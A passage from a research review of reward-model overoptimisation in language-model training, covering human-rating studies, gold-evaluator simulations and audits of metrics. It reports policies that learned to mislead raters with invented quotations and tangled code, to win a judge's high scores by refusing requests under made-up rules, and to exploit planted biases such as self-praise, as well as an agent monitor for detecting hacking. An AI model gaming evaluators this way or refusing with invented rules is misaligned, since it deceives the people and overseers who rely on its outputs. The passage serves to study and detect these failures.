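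In the best-known human comparison, by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This comparison overstates the benefit of the reward model, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. A fairer baseline is the team's 175-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written answers, and InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against it. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the preferences of its own labellers, although the new ones came from the same vendors.

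Some of this gain clearly came from better answers. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Human evaluators also found most of the trained models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model that won the famous comparison. Training had made its answers much more likeable, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

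The instructions to labellers also seem to have affected the model's answers. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this instruction led to such answers. Labellers may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

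### Translations selected by a learned metric

Translation offers a stricter test, because professional translators can count errors instead of stating a preference. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) compared translations selected by BLEURT with ones produced by the ordinary method, beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. To get the BLEURT selections, the team drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from the same model. BLEURT needs a reference translation, so they scored each candidate against all the others and chose the one with the highest average score.

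The translators gave 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. From English into German, the average penalty per sentence was 2.03 for beam search and 1.57 or 1.66 for BLEURT selection, depending on the version of the metric. With the newer version, major errors of terminology fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7. From German into English, the penalty fell from 0.35 to 0.30 or 0.27, but these differences were not statistically significant. BLEU, the older word-matching score, dropped sharply in both translation directions, even though the translators' penalties fell.

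BLEURT correctly scored the selected German translations as better, but it greatly overestimated their quality. It gave them an average of 79.0, compared with 75.6 for a human translation of the same texts. The professional raters gave the human translation a penalty of only 0.39, less than a quarter of the 1.66 they gave the selected translations. Regressional Goodhart predicts this combination of real quality and overestimation.

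The gains also depended on the candidates and the metric. When Freitag and colleagues drew candidates from a weaker translation model, selecting with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' average rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. They also tried two versions of COMET that need no reference. Ratings fell from 4.47 for beam search to 4.05 with one version and 3.44 with the other, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues point out that a candidate unlike all the others gets a low score when BLEURT averages over 1,000 comparisons. These versions of COMET score each candidate alone, so a single flaw in the metric was enough for a nonsensical translation to be chosen.

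A later experiment with the same kind of metric went much better. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used CometKiwi to choose among 1,024 translations from each of five Qwen2.5 language models. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese passages per model without selection and 50 with it. The average rating rose for every model:

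| Parameters | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. These gains are somewhat inflated because the baseline was a single random sample, which beam search usually beats. Tan and colleagues also tested selection rather than training, and selection is a gentle form of optimisation. Choosing the best of 1,024 moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 5.9, compared with 250 for the Reddit policy that wrote "pls halp". The two translation studies therefore support moderate optimisation, provided the candidates are decent and people check the results. They provide little evidence about what happens when a policy trains against the same metric for thousands of steps.

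### How confidence colours ratings

Raters who are not specialists judge differently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked whether answers contained each of ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same answers overall from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or errors in repeating information from the prompt.

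To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions told them to judge facts whether or not the answer fit the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then judge the details to match it.

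In the main experiment, a hidden instruction told the model to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The three researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

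Across all answers, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating. The correlation alone proves little, because good answers may sound more confident. Combined with the missed errors, it suggests that a reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training then makes language models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models. However, the models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

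When developers ask for humility, the bias can also favor hedging, as it did with InstructGPT. In both cases the evaluator learns to reward a style of speaking, and later raters with the same preference or instructions will judge that the model has improved.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks that, unlike writing summaries or chatbot answers, have an answer key, so that they could measure approval and accuracy separately.

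In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. Each task used 250 problems.

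The team trained the question-answering model twice, once against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and once against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. Only the question-answering results bear directly on learned evaluators, because the programming reward came from running tests rather than from a learned model.

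Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but the ratings did:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

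If accuracy is constant, the formula for approval implies that nearly all of the added approval went to wrong answers. The rise in approval equals the extra right answers accepted plus the extra wrong ones, and the rise in the error rate equals the extra wrong answers accepted minus the extra right ones. Solving the two equations for each row gives about 11, 8 and 14 extra wrong answers accepted per 100 answers. The number of right answers accepted fell by about 5 in the first case, rose by 1 in the second and did not change in the third.

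Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

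Before training, the model's arguments for wrong options were often easy to dismiss, for instance because they started out supporting one option and ended up supporting the other. After training, they were consistent and sometimes included invented evidence. One argument about academic publishing contained made-up quotations with precise economic figures, and the rater wrote that the statistics were decisive. The model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

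As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and concluded that major bugs had made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. At least one weakness is visible in the original paper, which lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. Without the passage, an evaluator cannot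 tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it will reward whichever sounds better.

Chandna and colleagues dispute how readily models learn to mislead people in a competent training run. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to do so. The original ratings still show that optimising against a poor evaluator can produce errors that attentive people miss, which the Reddit experiment did not show. But the ratings are not a reliable guide to how common such errors are when developers build the evaluator properly.

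### What human raters cannot settle

Even careful raters disagree, as InstructGPT's labellers did on more than a quarter of comparisons. Gehrmann cites 73% agreement among people judging whether a news article supports its summary. He found that two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of such summaries, although neither matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. If their mismatches with those labels were independent, the judges would agree only about 60% of the time. They may share a bias, as Gehrmann suspects, or they may often be right where the human label is wrong. It isn't possible to tell which from the ratings alone.

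Hiring more raters reduces random disagreement but makes a shared error worse. Suppose every wrong answer in Wen and colleagues' first case were equally convincing, and 25 people judged each one independently and took a majority vote. If each person had a 41% chance of accepting a wrong answer, as before the model's training, the panel would approve about 18% of the wrong answers. At 65%, the rate after training, it would approve about 94%.

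Time pressure also matters. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes, but these raters had three. People with no time limit wrote the answer key for the same questions, so humans were able to find the errors. Raters may spend even less time in everyday use. Wen and colleagues note that the crowdsourced votes companies use to train and advertise their models often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

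The most serious limitation is that raters may have the same bias that the evaluator learned from people like them. A human test will then show an improvement wherever the evaluator does. For example, testers and users liked a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, which should help with errors that a careful person can find. But Wen and colleagues screened their raters and paid them for accuracy, and the raters still accepted most of the wrong answers on the reading task.

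Developers can repair an evaluator in time when raters can easily see its failures, as with misspelt summaries and unrelated translations. When the failures look like good work, developers need evidence beyond the rater's impression, such as an answer key, the full set of tests or a specialist with enough time. It is unclear how far these findings apply to newer evaluators. The experiments described here tested reward models, learned metrics and a pair of unit tests, and none of them had people assess a policy trained on the scores of an LLM judge or a rubric.

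## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Using human judgements to track quality through a whole training run is too expensive, because differences between successive stages are often small and researchers need measurements at many stages and for many versions of the evaluator. Simulations therefore replace people with a gold evaluator.

The gold evaluator first compares pairs of answers. Researchers fit a weaker evaluator, the proxy, to those comparisons, just as a developer would fit a reward model to human choices. They then optimise a policy against the proxy. During optimisation, the gold evaluator scores samples of the policy's answers, but researchers do not use these scores in training. If the proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score has stopped rising, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors. This inference depends on the gold evaluator remaining a fair guide to quality,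 even for the unusual texts that an optimised policy writes.

### The curves found by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning. They scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero.

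Best-of-n is convenient for such experiments because its KL divergence from the starting policy can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, without measurement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends the method for this kind of study because it is reliable and easy to analyse, and says it can also be a strong method in its own right. In WebGPT, where a model answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

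Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score follows a simple curve for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, where the average answer is 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but 12 samples already give three quarters of that gain. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which requires about 200 billion samples, too many to draw in practice. With a worse proxy, where b is 0.4, the gain peaks at about 12 samples and falls to zero by about 1,400.

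For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks when log d equals a/b − 1 and falls to zero when log d equals a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and reaches zero at 148. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula for the true reward after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the result of an experiment with up to 60,000 well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, which is unfortunate because a developer can see only that score.

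These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the path on a single prompt is erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from 10 samples, a description of a tornado from 100, and a description of a pothole from 30,000. The gold evaluator gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55, so it too scored a worse answer above the right one.

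If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which answers move outside the range the proxy learned from. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause. The experiment measures the size of the effect but does not distinguish between these explanations.

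### What changes the curves

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, so larger proxies helped mostly because they took longer to exploit.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Extra data had to be new to help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons produced the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues later found one, a law of strongly diminishing returns.

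The policy's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to train stronger models against existing evaluators, though the result rests on only two policies, both far weaker than current ones.

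Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and overoptimisation also began at a higher KL divergence. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be used to set a safe limit for the other. The methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

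A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Their formula also allows a rough estimate of what fresh comparisons are worth. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

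d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Using k rounds instead of one adds b · d · log k to the gain. In the example with a at 1 and b at 0.4, the distance that eliminates the whole gain in one round would produce a gain of 3.4 standard deviations in two, almost twice the most that one round can achieve. This supports the premise that developers can repair errors as they appear. The calculation is too optimistic to take literally, since it implies that adding rounds improves the result without limit, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Adding rounds also doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

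At least one experiment with repeated updates had worse results than the formula suggests. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a proxy to predict a stronger expert model's scores and updated it as the policy changed. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

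### The same pattern without a reward model

Some training methods dispense with a separate evaluator. The exact solution of the standard objective links each answer's reward to its probability under the best policy. Turned around, the link gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when a developer compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to people's choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

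Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation can occur even when a policy has no evaluator to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the human comparisons from the Reddit project, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. This is a looser version of the gold-evaluator design, because people, not GPT-4, provided the training labels.

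With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Policies that were free to move far did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

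Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall by noting that very different policies can fit the same set of comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO penalty depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives the unrated third answer and splits the rest evenly between the first two. In a small artificial version of the problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

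They also checked how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted people's choices. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy was almost unrelated to summary quality, and for IPO the weak relationship disappeared when they compared only models of the same size. Training without a separate reward model still leads to errors, and they are still hard to detect with a fixed test.

### Plateau or collapse

The argument for optimising now depends partly on whether true quality collapses after its peak or merely stops improving. Optimising past the peak wastes computation in either case, but a collapse also loses quality the developer already had.

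Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found plateaus. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small Qwen and Llama reward models, in all four combinations, with a KL penalty and 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. To see how much of the apparent progress was real, they calculated

unearned share = 1 − (rise in gold score / rise in proxy score)

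The share ranged from 41% to 66% at the end of training. Ordinary noise would explain a constant share, since an evaluator whose score is half noise shows twice the real improvement. But in the one run described step by step, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, because the gold score levelled off at around step 370 while the proxy score kept rising. Across the experiments, the gold score never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

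The average stayed stable despite serious damage because the ordinary evaluation prompts contained few questions that tested whether a policy was truthful. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore asked 300 factual questions and roughly 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about the nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting models. Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up answers instead of giving them. They left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered, and the share that the Llama policy answered correctly dropped from 35% to 2%.

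Both reward models were trained on the same comparisons and predicted held-out preferences with the same accuracy, 79.8%. Neither rewarded factual correctness. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama model to responses that appeared diligent. Their accuracy did not show that training would lead one policy to fabricate information and the other to give evasive answers.

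Training amplified behaviours that earned extra reward, but not every behaviour that the reward models failed to penalise. Neither reward model penalised answers that adopted a wrong suggestion from the user, but neither clearly favoured them, and sycophancy stayed at about the same level. Heavy formatting did earn extra reward. It accounted for 35% of the unearned reward when a Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen reward model, but for none of it under best-of-n, which can only select from what the starting policy already writes.

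Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. With a much weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. This fits Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding if the penalty works by stopping the policy before it reaches the point where the gold score starts to fall. The penalty would not prevent a decline that begins within the distance it allows, and the next experiment suggests that this can happen.

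### Outputs that deceived the gold evaluator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether LLM judges are safer to train against if they write out their reasoning before giving a score. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its grades to train judges based on Qwen3 models. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold evaluator's. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

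Policies trained with judges that did not reason overoptimised severely. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores rose for a time and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop but did not prevent it. The policies also exploited the judge under KL penalties at all four weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept climbing, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The scores did not reveal a failure that Liu and colleagues found by reading the outputs. In all 100 examples they inspected from a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a statement that the refusal was correct. The gold evaluator gave these outputs high scores even though its instructions told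 it to mark down text designed to win a high score. More specific warnings did not help.

The same outputs did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy won 89.6% of the time in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% of the time on the benchmark's technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar strategy and won 90.8% of the time in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Policies trained from Qwen models scored much lower, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

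The Llama policies' outputs have the form of adversarial Goodhart, since they manipulate the evaluator rather than just drifting away from the data it was trained on. This does not require any intention to deceive, because trial and error over hundreds of steps could find and reinforce such outputs.

Agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of answers gave no warning of how training would turn out. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

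| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning not learned from the gold evaluator | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold evaluator | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
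| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold evaluator | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Of these five judges, the one with the highest agreement led to ordinary overoptimisation, while the one with the lowest produced policies whose gold scores kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses a similar design, gives a reason why such tests fall short. Some pairs of answers change the policy more than others, so it matters which pairs the proxy and the gold evaluator disagree on as well as how often they disagree. A fixed test does not include the new pairs that the policy produces as it changes.

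The table also suggests how the deception came about. Reasoning alone was not enough to keep the gold score rising. The judge had to learn its reasoning from the gold evaluator, and it probably acquired the same weaknesses. Training a policy against the judge would then reward errors that the gold evaluator also missed. Reward hacking usually produces a gap between the two scores, but here the gap closed because both evaluators were wrong in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had listed correlation between reward models as one reason their simulation might not carry over to real training.

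This limits what any gold-evaluator experiment can establish. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the design by arguing that a fixed bias in either evaluator shifts its curve up or down by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This holds if the bias adds the same amount throughout training, but a preference for some feature adds more as the feature spreads through the policy's answers. If the gold evaluator has that preference, its curve can rise while quality falls. A divergence between the curves is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting something the evaluators disagree about, but the absence of a divergence is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting them.

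Using several gold evaluators from different developers makes a shared error less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as met only when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agreed. Each of these models matched medical and scientific graders about as well as human graders match one another, but the researchers describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Liu and colleagues' policy produced outputs that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted, a problem that reading a hundred answers was enough to expose. Both models come from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether a mixed panel would have accepted the same outputs.

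### A known bias added to a clean judge

Another way around an unreliable gold evaluator is to plant the error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which one judge grades answers against a rubric and a second judge checks for a particular feature. The policy's reward is

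reward = rubric score + 0.5 · (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers know what the bias is and how much reward it contributes, which they could never know for a judge's natural errors. They use the rubric score, which they call the clean reward, to estimate quality. This score comes from a language model with its own biases, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the model's by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

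The researchers tested four features: certain favoured words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They added each in turn to training on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations, with a policy of 4 billion parameters. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward rose while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The exceptions were polite closings in VerInstruct and the rigid format in HealthBench. The researchers suspect the policy seldom produced these features because they were so rare in those tasks, which left training little to reinforce.

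They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the bonus had become a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. To explain the differences in timing, they computed an odds ratio for each feature over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than poor ones, and a value below 1 means the opposite.

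| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Hacking began earlier when the feature overlapped more with good answers. A feature that accompanies good work is reinforced along with it, whereas the reward for one that tends to appear in poor answers has to outweigh their lower rubric scores. The highest odds ratios are close to 1, however, so the features exploited early were roughly neutral. The long delay for self-praise, which at first went with worse answers, stands out in the table. With only six runs, the pattern is only suggestive, but it implies that the biases hardest to tell apart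 from good work may also be among the first that a policy exploits. It also implies that the absence of hacking after 100 or even 400 steps is weak evidence that hacking won't begin later.

The size of the bonus also affected when hacking began. For favoured words in HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. After that, the speed of hacking depended more on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the rigid format only 66% of the time. During training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the answers the researchers counted, whatever the size of the bonus.

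The policies also became worse at their tasks than policies trained on the clean reward alone:

| Reward used in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With favoured words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With rigid format | 27.3 | not hacked |
| With polite closing | not hacked | 43.2 |

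IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, so its scores do not depend on a judge. All three hacked policies scored below the starting policy on it. On HealthBench, only the self-praising policy scored below the starting policy. The other two improved, though by much less than they would have with a clean reward, and a developer might have been satisfied with the result. On Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the policy that learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores for the same habits.

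Because the onsets are known, CHERRL can also test whether developers could notice hacking without access to the clean reward. The researchers gave the training logs to an agent, a language model with tools for sampling answers and computing statistics. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards but had no information about the planted bias. It placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late for the slow-spreading format, at a cost of about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 points in training and could not investigate further, missed three of the six cases. The agent examined complete logs after training had finished, when it could compare early answers with late ones, so the test does not show how soon it would have detected hacking during a live run. The test also covered only runs in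 which hacking had occurred, so it gives no rate of false alarms.

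## Audits of the evaluators themselves

Human ratings and simulations reveal an evaluator's errors once a policy has begun to exploit them. An audit examines the evaluator before anyone trains a model on its scores, to find its errors earlier.

### Letting a metric choose among 100 translations

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) warned in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that researchers should know which bad translations a learned metric scores highly before they optimise towards it. They studied COMET, which matched human ratings better than word-matching metrics did, but its scores came without explanations, so its faults were hard to spot.

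The researchers use a small amount of optimisation to probe COMET. They sample 100 translations of a sentence from a translation model, score each against the whole set with COMET, as Freitag and colleagues did with BLEURT, and select the one with the highest score. They then compare the mistakes in the selected translations with those in translations that other metrics pick from the same 100.

They did this for about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between German and English. In one sentence, a musician called Green leaves a band in 1970, and COMET picked a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". COMET picked translations like these even when most of the 100 samples had the right number or name.

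The researchers used a program to compare the numbers in each source and translation, then checked the mismatches by hand. They found errors in 4.4% of numbers when BLEU was used to choose the translation, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version, even though that version was trained on detailed error annotations.

An ordinary test had missed the problem. At an annual comparison of translation metrics in 2021, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation higher than a version with swapped numbers. That test isolated a single flaw, but the candidates a system has to choose among usually differ in many ways at once. The choice then depends on how much a wrong number lowers the score compared with the other differences.

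Amrhein and Sennrich measured this by changing one detail of a human translation at a time. Altering a number lowered the score from the 2020 version by 0.037 on average, altering a name by 0.068, and altering an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing a single digit lowered it by only 0.011 to 0.024. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a slight difference in wording could change the score more than a wrong year.

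The fault was not easy to repair. The researchers retrained the 2020 version on its original 640,000 examples plus 61,000 with corrupted numbers or names and lower scores. On a scale where 100 means that all numbers match, the winning translations improved from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. Selection with BLEU still did better, at 93.9 and 91.4. The usual measure of a metric's quality, its correlation with human rankings of translation systems, changed by no more than 0.006 on average, so a developer who tracked only that correlation would have missed both the fault and its partial repair.

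### A hotel review that BLEURT scored highly against anything

Selecting translations with BLEURT improved English-to-German translation in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues. But *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on BLEURT in the same language direction led to a collapse. The model produced 12 candidate translations of each sentence, and training shifted probability towards those with higher scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues tried six metrics in six language directions.

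After training with BLEURT as the reward, the English-to-German model gave the same German sentence as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical one for another 386. The sentence praises a hotel's location and staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT compares a translation with a reference without using the source. It scored this sentence 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against a wish for constant sunshine. During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

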